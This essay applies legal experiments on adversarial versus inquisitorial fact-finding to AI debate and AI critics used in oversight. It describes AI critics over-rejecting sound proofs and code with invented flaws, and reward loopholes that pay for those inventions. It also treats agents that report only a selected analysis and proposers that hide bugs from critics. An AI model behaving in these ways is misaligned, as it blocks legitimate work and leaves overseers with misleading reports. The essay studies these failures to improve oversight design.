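Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a criminal case and decide which facts to look for and which to present. In the case, two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together and met at a tavern to talk. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence required.

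Each student had five opportunities to buy facts, and each fact cost more points than the last. The students believed that their pay depended partly on how many points they had left. Half were "client-centred" attorneys, who represented one of the parties and expected to earn more if it won. The other half were "court-centred" attorneys, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned the other attorney's role. Without telling the students, the researchers set the share of purchased facts that favoured each student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

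Partisans did not search harder in general. The average numbers of facts that students bought when the opposing attorney had the same role were:

| Facts favouring the attorney's side | Client-centred | Court-centred |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Client-centred attorneys bought significantly more facts than court-centred ones only when the evidence was against them. For court-centred attorneys, who had no side, the researchers chose one of the parties arbitrarily. With the evidence split 25–75, two opposing partisans together bought 44.5 facts on average, and two court-centred attorneys bought 42.5. Partisanship therefore mainly changed who did the searching. This finding is weaker than the first premise of the case for partisans, that each side searches hard.

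The students then chose which facts to give the judge. Lind and colleagues scored these selections on an index where 0 means an attorney passed on the same mixture of facts they had found, and 1 means they passed on only favourable facts. Court-centred attorneys scored close to 0, and client-centred attorneys averaged about 0.9.

To see what a judge would have received, the researchers matched students into pairs after the experiment. An adversarial pair had two client-centred attorneys, an inquisitorial pair had two court-centred ones, and a mixed pair had one of each. The table shows the share of facts favouring one party, who is represented by the client-centred attorney in the mixed pairs:

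| Share in the facts found | Inquisitorial pair | Adversarial pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

Opposing partisans gave the judge an accurate picture of a balanced case but made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Each type of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between types, so adversarial pairs did not make up for this distortion by providing more information.

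The distortion came almost entirely from unequal searching. Suppose each partisan attorney presents every favourable fact and nothing else. The attorney with the weaker case buys 27.5 facts, of which 25%, or about 6.9, are favourable. The opponent buys 17, of which 75%, or about 12.8, are favourable. The weaker side then supplies 6.9 of the 19.7 facts presented, or 35%, close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues observed. If both attorneys had bought the same number of facts, the weaker side would have supplied 25%, even though each attorney hid everything unfavourable.

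Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the weaker side's extra searching. The facts that attorneys find may not represent all the evidence, and searching further protects the weaker side against bad luck. But the weaker side also searches more when the facts are representative and it deserves to lose. In that case, they acknowledged, the judge does not see the full strength of the better case.

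How much this matters depends on the judge's standard of proof. A judge who sides with whichever party has more facts will reach the same verdict whether the split is 25–75 or 36–64. A judge who convicts only if at least 70% of the facts point to guilt would convict on the original evidence and acquit on what the partisans present. Zywicki points out in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* that extra searching is wasted if it strengthens a weak case without changing the result. If the searching does change the result, the new result may be worse.

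The client-centred students seem to have known they were being selective. They rated their own actions as more biased and less fair than court-centred students rated theirs. Students also estimated the overall evidence fairly accurately. When 25% of the facts they found were favourable, they put the overall share at 31% on average, and when 75% were favourable, they put it at 70%. Much of the selection was therefore probably strategic.

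One result suggested sincere error. Client-centred attorneys presented slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan, with an average index of about 0.85 instead of 0.95. Lind and colleagues suspected that strong opposition made them so eager to win that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. In support of this, attorneys who overestimated the share of favourable facts also tended to present more unfavourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel offer the strategic explanation that an attorney may disclose a damaging fact early because the opponent will reveal it anyway. Defence lawyers often ask their own clients about their criminal records for this reason.

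### Witnesses whom one side has interviewed

The attorneys in Lind and colleagues' experiment could select facts but not alter them. Witnesses are easier to influence. In two studies reported in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980), psychology students watched a film of a fight and testified about it a week later. Before testifying, each witness spoke to another student playing a lawyer, who either represented one of the parties or had a nonadversarial role. The first study had 52 witnesses and the second had 51.

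In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also influenced people who had not seen the film and had to judge the case from the testimony, changing both their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible. The lawyer's partisan role therefore affected their judgments through witnesses who had no client and nothing to gain.

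The effect depended on the lawyer. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to have more influence than students, and noted that real courts may have safeguards their simulation lacked. Cross-examination could be one, but it works best against a witness who is saying something definite and false. It may be less effective against a sincere witness whose account has shifted in emphasis.

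An AI critic can have the same kind of influence if it is allowed to question other systems. Suppose it asks a separate model, "What could make this program crash?" and shows the judge only the reply. The reply may look like an independent opinion, but the critic worded the question as if there were a flaw to find.

### Private and correlated information

In Lind and colleagues' experiment, attorneys bought facts from a common pool, but in many disputes one party knows something that the other does not. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek studied this situation in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). A referee had to decide between two parties, called Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong. Mr. Wrong deserved to lose and held information that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented all the facts, and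 the referee did nothing until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding and the parties were only witnesses.

The better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew about the fact Mr. Wrong was hiding. When he knew nothing about it (private information), the inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately. When he had a clue to it (correlated information), adversarial procedure uncovered more and led to more accurate decisions.

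Suppose a plumber repairs a pipe and the kitchen floods the next day. The plumber tells the court that the joint was tight, but a photograph on the plumber's phone shows it was loose. If the homeowner does not know about the photograph, the information is private. The homeowner has no reason to ask for it, the plumber will not volunteer it, and a passive judge cannot ask. An investigating judge who routinely asks tradespeople for their records might find it.

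Now suppose that the homeowner saw the plumber photograph the joint. Their information is correlated, because the homeowner knows roughly what the plumber has. The homeowner, whose kitchen flooded, also has a strong reason to keep asking until the plumber produces the photograph. An investigating judge has less reason to persist, and may never ask the question that would reveal what the homeowner saw.

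Zywicki's summary of the experimental evidence is too favourable to partisans. He describes adversarial procedure as especially good at uncovering private information and cites Lind and colleagues, but neither attorney in their experiment had any private information. Block and colleagues tested cases with private information and found that adversarial procedure uncovered it less well than inquisitorial procedure when the opponent had no hint of it.

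### Verdicts when the decisive fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither procedure reveals the decisive fact. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied how referees decided these disputes. Shin's theory predicts an advantage for adversarial judges because they should hold a better-informed party's silence against it, but the referees did not reason this way. In the published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004), the inquisitorial referees were more accurate.

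This comparison needs some caution because the two procedures reveal different facts, so the disputes left unresolved under one may have been harder than those left unresolved under the other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that judges will draw the right conclusion from silence. Models of partisan fact-finding often rely on that ability, and people did not show it here even in a simple game.

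Referees in the adversarial condition were also more inclined to divide the money equally. An equal split is an understandable response to two contradictory stories, but it rewards concealment. If 100 units are at stake and Mr. Wrong deserves none of them, hiding the decisive fact from a referee who splits the money equally earns him 50. A judge in an AI debate makes the same mistake by assigning a 50% probability whenever neither side can prove its case. A critic could then do well against a sound answer just by making the question look undecided.

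### How realistic the experiments are

Diamond and Zeisel mainly object that the laboratory versions of the two procedures differ more than real courts do. In continental Europe, too, prosecution and defence oppose each other, and lawyers suggest most of the evidence. The judge asks most of the questions, but the lawyers may add their own. Some American judges also intervene actively. Diamond and Zeisel conclude that better results for the adversarial version in the laboratory are little evidence of which real system is better, and that the best procedure may lie between the extremes.

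The experiments also use "inquisitorial" to mean different things. In the 1972 experiment, one person presented all the facts. In the 1973 experiment, two attorneys had instructions to help the court, and in Block and colleagues' work, a referee controlled the fact-finding. Only the referee resembles an investigating judge. The results therefore cannot be combined into an overall rating of either procedure.

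Lind and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in advance. They described their versions as pure examples and said the results apply to a real legal system only to the extent that it resembles them. This is less of a limitation for AI debate than for law, because a developer can build a judge that never asks a question or a critic whose reward depends only on the verdict. The basic debate game is closer to the laboratory version of adversarial procedure than any court is.

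Diamond and Zeisel also question whether practicing lawyers would do the extra searching in weak cases that the students did. Each student had only one case, but an overworked public defender has many and might neglect a weak case to concentrate on more promising ones. Whether an AI critic would behave like the student or the public defender depends on how its developer allocates computing power. A critic with a fixed budget for each answer has no reason to save any of it. A critic that can spread one budget over a thousand answers may ignore those that look sound, which would reduce false alarms but could also cause it to miss well-hidden flaws.

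Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that students represent the public. That objection is stronger for AI systems, which may not share the students' reluctance to mislead or their limited patience for searching. The experiments are better evidence of how a procedure's incentives work than of how large any effect would be in AI debate.

### Accuracy and the feeling of fairness

Much of the enthusiasm for adversarial procedure comes from studies of whether people consider it fair. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were accused of wrongdoing they knew they hadn't committed. After an adversarial or nonadversarial trial, the students learned whether they had been found guilty or innocent. They considered the adversarial procedure fairer. In another of Thibaut and Walker's studies, which Diamond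 and Zeisel found impressive, French and German students preferred the adversarial procedure, as American and English students did.

The preference extends to expert evidence. In Hudson's study, people who read a court transcript rated trials with opposing experts as fairer than trials with a court-appointed expert. Such opinions matter for legal institutions. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only by considering how participants see them.

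But people can find a procedure fair without believing it is the best way to discover the truth. In experiments by Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, the public associated adversarial procedure with fair treatment and inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy. People also saw some disputes, such as who committed a murder, as mainly about truth, and others, such as whether somebody had behaved reasonably, as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when its procedure suited the dispute.

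Thibaut and Walker, the best-known experimental advocates of adversarial procedure, came to a similar view. As Sevier recounts, they argued in 1978 that adversarial procedure suits legal cases, which they saw as conflicts over how to divide something fairly, and that purely scientific disputes should be settled inquisitorially. Disputes over whether a program crashes or a proof is valid are much closer to scientific ones, so Thibaut and Walker might not have recommended adversarial procedure for checking AI answers.

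A feeling of fairness could even make oversight worse. To find out what makes adversarial procedure appealing, Thibaut and Walker separated three of its features: two attorneys instead of one, attorneys who side with their clients, and clients' freedom to choose their attorneys. Each feature increased the parties' satisfaction equally, but only the presence of two attorneys made a difference to observers. People watching two AI systems argue might likewise find the debate reassuring because both sides have a voice, even if neither has the information needed to settle the question.

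### What the proposer and the critic each know

A critic told to attack a sound answer is in much the same position as the client-centred attorney with 25% of the evidence. It has the strongest reason to keep searching and will present almost nothing that helps the other side, while a proposer with a strong case may stop early. The judge will then see the answer as more doubtful than it is, even if everything the critic presents is true. The earlier calculation suggests that equal searching would remove much of this distortion, but only if the proposer uses its share of the computing budget.

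Making the proposer candid would not help if the critic remained partisan. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, the evidence from such mixed pairs favoured the partisan by about 8 to 13 percentage points more than the facts warranted. These figures cover only selective emphasis, since the law students could not invent facts. A critic can also allege a crash that never happens.

If the proposer and the critic can both see the complete answer, conditions favour adversarial procedure at least as much as they did with Block and colleagues' correlated information. The critic can find out whether the merge program crashes on an empty list without the proposer's cooperation. Michael and colleagues' debates were similar, because both debaters could see the whole story and only the judge could not. Good results from such debates are weak evidence about cases where one debater has information the other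 lacks.

Two systems can have different information about the same answer. When a proposer deliberately hides a bug in 5,000 lines of code, the bug's location is nearly private to the proposer, even though the critic can read every line. A critic that is a copy of the proposer may have a clue, since it can consider where it would have hidden a bug, which moves the situation back towards correlated information.

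Information is plainly private when the critic sees only the finished product. Suppose an AI research agent runs 300 subgroup analyses and reports the one with the most striking result. A critic that has only the report can say the result looks selected, but it cannot name the other 299 analyses. The judge should not treat this vagueness as a sign that the report is sound, because the critic had no way of finding the missing analyses.

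Block and colleagues' results suggest two ways to deal with this. The judge, or a neutral system working for the judge, can demand a log of everything the agent did, as an investigating judge would. Or the developer can give the critic the log, or at least a list of the analyses in it, so that the critic knows what to ask for.

The proposer likewise needs to know which tests the critic has run, so it can ask for any favourable results the critic has left out.

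## How AI critics come to report flaws that are not there

An AI critic can raise false alarms even if nobody has assigned it a side. These false alarms can come from the training reward, the critic's instructions, or the rule for combining several critics' verdicts.

### The right score for the wrong reasons

While building a model to write and check mathematical proofs, the Chinese company DeepSeek came across a reward that a model could earn by inventing flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a verifier, which reads a proof in ordinary language, lists any problems and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. Because the verifier is rewarded for scoring accurately, it has no incentive to favor high or low scores.

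Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If *s* is their score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the verifier's first reward was

*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

*R*_format is 1 if the response contains a list of problems and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward discourages false alarms only on sound proofs, where a verifier that invents a fatal error and gives the proof 0 earns nothing. Suppose a flawed proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the mathematicians give it 0. One critique points out the division, and another faults the proof's correct use of a theorem. Both give the proof 0, so both earn the full reward, and nothing in the training favours the accurate one.

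The second critique is right that the proof is bad, but the flaw it reports is not there. In a debate, a judge might check the alleged flaw, find nothing wrong and accept the proof.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, which they call a meta-verifier:

1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians read its critiques and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the alleged problems existed and justified the score.
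3. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings.
4. They trained the verifier further, with the meta-verifier's rating *R*_meta as an extra factor in its reward: *R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta.

Because the factors are multiplied, a critique needs both the right score and real problems to be rewarded. The complaint about the theorem now gets a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The method depends on the meta-verifier having an easier job than the verifier, and Shao and colleagues argue that it does because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one.

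On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier rated the critiques, and the verifier had just been rewarded in training for critiques that the meta-verifier rated highly.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to models that check images. The verifier has to explain its verdict only when it rejects an image, and a separate model rates whether the explanation identifies a real fault.

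### Training mostly on flawed work

A critic may still reject sound work even when its reasons are checked. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for university-level proofs and measured the effect of each training stage on 94 unseen proofs. The verifier also had no assigned side.

| Stage of training | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
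| Before training | 52% | 24% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67% | 35% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72% | 34% |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 80% | 43% |
| About 1,200 sound proofs added | 77% | 19% |

Rewarding good reasons helped the verifier catch flawed proofs but made almost no difference to its false alarms on sound ones. The composition of the training data mattered much more. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for the experts to label, and most turned out to contain errors. After training on them, the verifier rejected more of both sound and flawed proofs. Its ability to tell them apart, measured by *d*′, stayed at about 1.0, so the extra data seem only to have lowered its threshold for reporting a flaw.

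To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept the repaired proofs that strong models accepted. The false alarm rate fell from 43% to 19%, and *d*′ rose to about 1.6. The test set had only 94 proofs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding model, also learned mostly from flawed work. Contractors paid by McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to confirm that a critic model missed each bug at least one time in three. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered answer. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

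The contractors had instructions to prefer critiques without invented bugs or trivial complaints, so the reward did penalize false alarms. Planting bugs also made the ratings more reliable, since a contractor who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse. But the two main test sets contained only answers with known bugs, so they could not show how often CriticGPT would object to correct code.

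In a smaller test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The critic was therefore useful, although roughly three-quarters of its objections were unfounded or minor.

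The search that trades CriticGPT's completeness against false alarms forced the critic to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it, kept the most promising attempts, and repeated this until it had 28 candidates. It then chose the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + *λ* × number of passages quoted.

Suppose critiques are ranked by their score plus a bonus, *λ*, for each passage they quote. One critique quotes two passages and scores 1.5, and another quotes five and scores 0.9. The first ranks higher when *λ* is 0.1, by 1.7 to 1.4, but the second ranks higher when *λ* is 0.3, by 2.4 to 2.1. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so a developer who measured only recall would favour the models that invented more.

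Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique removed some of its false alarms, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. Compared with the critiques of contractors working alone, they were more complete but contained more of both. The contractors were experienced programmers who could run the code. A judge in a debate would often be less able to filter out false alarms.

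### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen tested five models, including GPT-4o, which rejected more correct programs when it also had to explain and fix them. They gave each model a correct and a buggy program for each of over 700 tasks and used three prompts, none of which assigned a side. The first prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

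The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 tasks. These rejections are false alarms, but Jin and Chen call them "false negatives" because they use "positive" to mean a program that meets its requirement.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
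| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

Under the fullest prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones than when it gave only a verdict. GPT-4o's misses fell from 2.4% to zero and Llama's from 17% to 6%. This pattern is what a lower threshold for reporting flaws would produce. The prompt told the models to give the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation presumably didn't lead them to reject a program. The request for a fix seems to have been enough to make them reject more.

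Most of the false alarms cited invented flaws. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, 48% alleged faulty logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then gave an explanation that supported accepting it.

As a remedy, Jin and Chen proposed testing the fix. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, their filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs generated by GPT-4o:

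- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix changed nothing, and the filter reverses the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the "correction" broke a working program, and the filter again reverses the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model gets up to two chances to reconsider, and otherwise the rejection stands.

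The filter cut the average false alarm rate on HumanEval across the five models from 55% to 16%, while misses rose slightly for most models. However, much of this reduction depends on the original program's tests. A developer with thorough tests could run them without a critic, and where the tests are poor, the filter may let bugs through.

A replication by Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, suggests that the problem is now much smaller than these rates imply. Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models. With the original scoring, these models rejected 20% of supposedly correct programs under the fullest prompt, compared with an average of 61% in Jin and Chen's results. Many of those rejections were justified. One benchmark's released tests contained checks that never ran, and counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed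 Farrag's own first audit.

With corrected labels, asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict still raised the newer models' false alarm rate, but only from 3.7% of correct programs to 5.9%. If 10% of programs were buggy, about 75% of rejections would be right with the verdict-only prompt and 65% with the longer one. The longer prompt does give the developer an explanation and a fix to check. Among correct rejections, 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests, and model judges found that nearly all the explanations identified the actual bug. Farrag also reran the filter with the benchmark's hidden tests, and it reversed 62 of 195 false alarms, a weaker result than the original.

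### Telling a critic to be strict

An instruction to be sceptical has a larger effect. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning research proposals taken from papers submitted to a conference. The labels were based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Under a standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The researchers then told the models to treat a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified. This instruction shifted the burden of proof without assigning the models a side, since they could still approve proposals.

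Approvals of unsound proposals fell to 20%, but rejections of sound ones rose from 8% to 64%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, good or bad, which made it useless as a critic. Claude Opus 4.6 improved overall, rejecting 72% of unsound proposals instead of 28%, though it also rejected 34% of sound ones instead of 3%. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore correct one model's leniency but make another reject proposals indiscriminately. Unlike the models, the conference reviewers had seen the results of the research, so some of the supposed errors on both sides may be defensible.

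Models also differ in how often they report false flaws, even when nobody tells them to be strict. On 888 proofs, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected about 21% of the valid ones, almost always because it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of valid proofs, but it accepted 62% of invalid ones. Because over-criticism is not a general trait of AI critics, a developer has to measure it for each model and prompt.

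### Critics with an assigned role

Unlike the critics described so far, those in *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) were assigned a side to argue. The experiments used TRUST, a system that assesses political statements by having one model read them critically, another charitably and a third neutrally. The critical model has to distance itself from the statement and look for opposing evidence, while the charitable one looks for what is legitimate in it. All the models received a fact-checking report, and a separate model then judged which stance each resulting text had actually taken.

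In ordinary runs of the system, the critical model kept to its role in 80% of 150 texts and the charitable one in 10%. Revising the prompt to instruct the charitable model to look for a valid core even in a refuted statement helped, but the choice of model also mattered. On English statements, Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 39% of the time.

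Dietrich tested the critical role separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash, grouping its texts by the score it gave each statement for factual quality:

| Factual quality | Texts | Kept to the critical role |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 22 | 100% |
| Poor | 72 | 78% |
| Neutral or better | 56 | 0% |

For example, one statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view that mainstream economists support. In two of five runs, the critic wrote a defense of it.

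This is encouraging because it suggests that a model told to attack may stop when the facts are plainly against it. But the critic supplied the factual scores itself, so it might have given a higher score because its text had drifted towards approval. The classifier also judged only the stance of a text, and a critic can make true or false claims whether or not it keeps to its role.

The result also seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' game, in which the trained critic objected even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A likely explanation is that Dietrich's critics were only prompted, while Kenton and colleagues' critic was trained with rewards for votes against the solution. If so, tests on prompted critics will underestimate how much a trained critic exaggerates. This remains a conjecture because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including subject and models.

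Softening an adversarial instruction may not help much. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a test of debate for cleaning up data, using six instructions for the critic. The harshest told it to find errors and challenge every claim, which comes close to assigning it a side. Others asked it to verify facts, work through a checklist or act as a constructive collaborator. Debate beat a single model at detecting errors under all six instructions. When the task was to generate an output, debate never clearly helped and often made the result worse, because the critic was more likely to damage a good output than to fix a bad one. The constructive critic improved detection the most, by 27 percentage points, but was among the worst at generation.

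These figures describe the final outputs, not the critic's allegations, so they are indirect evidence about false alarms. But they suggest that removing the hostile language from a prompt leaves much of the problem in place.

### When any one critic can reject

Developers often run several critics on the same answer, or the same critic several times. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports an error. None of the checks is assigned to argue for or against the proof. The rationale is that subtle errors are easy to overlook, so one check finding an error should count for more than the others finding none.

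The same rule multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm. If each check wrongly rejects a sound answer with probability *F*, and the checks err independently, then *n* checks reject it with probability

1 − (1 − *F*)^*n*.

With *F* at 5%, a sound answer faces a 19% chance of rejection from four checks, 34% from eight and 96% from 64. The alternatives have costs of their own. Suppose that one critic catches 40% of flawed answers and rejects 5% of sound ones, and that a developer uses nine such critics:

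| Rule for rejecting an answer | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic objects (no others used) | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of nine objects | 99% | 37% |
| At least five of nine object | 27% | Almost none |
| Any one of nine objects and a further check confirms the flaw | 98% | 9% |

The last row assumes that the further check upholds 90% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones. A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it catches fewer flaws than a single critic because most critics overlook any given flaw. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, majority voting barely improved on a single check.

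Confirming each objection looks like the best of these rules, and it is close to what Shao and colleagues did when they used models to label new proofs. They generated many critiques of each proof and, whenever a critique reported a problem, had the meta-verifier check that critique several times. A critique counted only if most of those checks upheld it, and a proof received a low score only if enough of the upheld critiques agreed on that score.

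The formula overstates the growth of false alarms when the checks come from the same model. Kong and colleagues had their verifier check each proof eight times and accepted a proof only if it passed every time. A single check rejected 19% of sound proofs, so eight independent checks would have rejected about 81%. The actual figure was 21%, evidently because the verifier rejected much the same sound proofs each time. Rejections of flawed proofs rose from 77% to 85%, a gain that outweighs the increase of two percentage points in false alarms.

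Huang and colleagues' most effective version checks the whole proof, then progressively smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini and up to seven checks, the share of supposedly sound proofs it rejected rose from 8% to 15%, again far below the 45% expected if the checks made mistakes independently. Critics built on different models probably share fewer mistakes, so mixing them could catch more flaws, but the false alarm rate would likely also rise closer to the one the formula gives.

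### Rejections that turn out to be justified

Some of those extra rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases where GPT-5 had rejected a proof labelled as sound, and found that it had identified a critical error in nine, a minor error in nine, and no real error in two. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, gave nonsensical objections in 18 of its 20. Scoring against the labels alone would have counted both models' rejections as equally mistaken.

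A correct final answer is an even less reliable sign that an objection is false. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) selected 195 solutions in which a small model had reached the right number, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the reasoning was sound, without telling it which answers were right. GPT-5.4 refuted 181 of the solutions. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 they reviewed. The small model had mostly reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

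The critic is right to raise such an objection if the judge has to decide whether the reasoning works. But when the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is correct, as in Kenton and colleagues' game, an accurate criticism of the reasoning can lead to the wrong verdict.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) reports a case with better evidence about who was right. It describes a system for open mathematical problems in which an author model writes and revises a proof and a critic model looks for gaps and errors. The critic has no side and may accept the proof. It remembers earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds, and a proof counts as finished only if a fresh copy also accepts it. Expert referees graded the results in a competition with ten research problems.

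On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, yet the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. On the tenth, the critic with a memory accepted intermediate versions seven times, but fresh copies of the critic rejected all of them. The referees sided with the fresh copies and said the proof needed major revisions. On the eighth, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a claim that neither the proof nor its references established.

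A proof that needs minor revisions has some faults, so the critic of the third proof may have exaggerated real faults rather than invented them. Replacing that critic with fresh copies did not change the outcome, which fits the pattern in Kong and colleagues' repeated checks. A fresh copy can correct a critic that has grown too used to a proof, but it will probably share any excessive strictness that comes from the model itself.

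## What a critic's side does to the verdict in AI debates

The judge largely determines whether a critic's false alarms do any harm. Researchers have measured judges' verdicts in AI debates since 2023, first with debaters assigned answers to defend and more recently with critics that could choose their stance.

### Debates with assigned answers

The stories in Michael and colleagues' debates were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and a judge who had not read them could expect to be right half the time by guessing. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy. Many of their mistakes in consultancies came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, according to Zhang and colleagues, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote that evidence.

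Khan and colleagues used language models tuned to be persuasive as debaters. Quanta Magazine reports that weaker AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time with these debaters, compared with 54% in tests without debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges also become more accurate when the debaters have trained against copies of themselves.

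Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind (2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues note in their review that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. So some of debate's earlier success probably came from showing judges passages they had not read.

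All these experiments gave the judge two answers, one right and one wrong. A judge who picks the wrong one both accepts a false answer and rejects a true one, so we can't tell from the verdict whether an exaggerated criticism or a slick defence misled the judge. An experiment can separate these causes only if the judge accepts or rejects a single answer.

### The objection to forced advocacy

Roger's objection to random sides in *Open consultancy* also applies to comparisons with debate, because an adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak rival. A small calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose the judge accepts a true case with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. With random assignment, the judge's accuracy is

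(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2.

If the adviser instead chooses, and chooses the right answer with probability *p*, accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose a judge who hears from a single critic is persuaded 90% of the time when the critic argues for the right answer (*a*) and 60% of the time when it argues for the wrong one (*b*). If the critic's side is assigned at random, the judge is right 65% of the time. If the critic chooses its side and picks the right answer 90% of the time (*p*), the judge is right 85% of the time. A debate that leaves judges 75% accurate is therefore ten points better than the first setup and ten points worse than the second, although the judge is equally gullible in both.

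The DeepMind researchers included versions in which a model chose its answer. In open debate, one debater defended the answer the model would have given anyway, and the other had to oppose it. The transcripts and accuracy were almost the same as in ordinary debate. One of the researchers later acknowledged that open consultancy had done somewhat better.

Khan replied to Roger that judges who aren't experts can hardly tell truth from lies when they hear only one adviser. A model can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational and also that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one of these arguments may accept it. In a debate the judge has to compare them. This is a good point about the accuracy figure, since a judge can score well under open consultancy just by deferring to an adviser who is usually right. Rewarding the adviser for convincing such a judge gives it no reason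 to prefer the truth. But Roger's objection about baselines still stands, because an experiment that forces the adviser to defend wrong answers cannot show that debate beats the best available use of one adviser.

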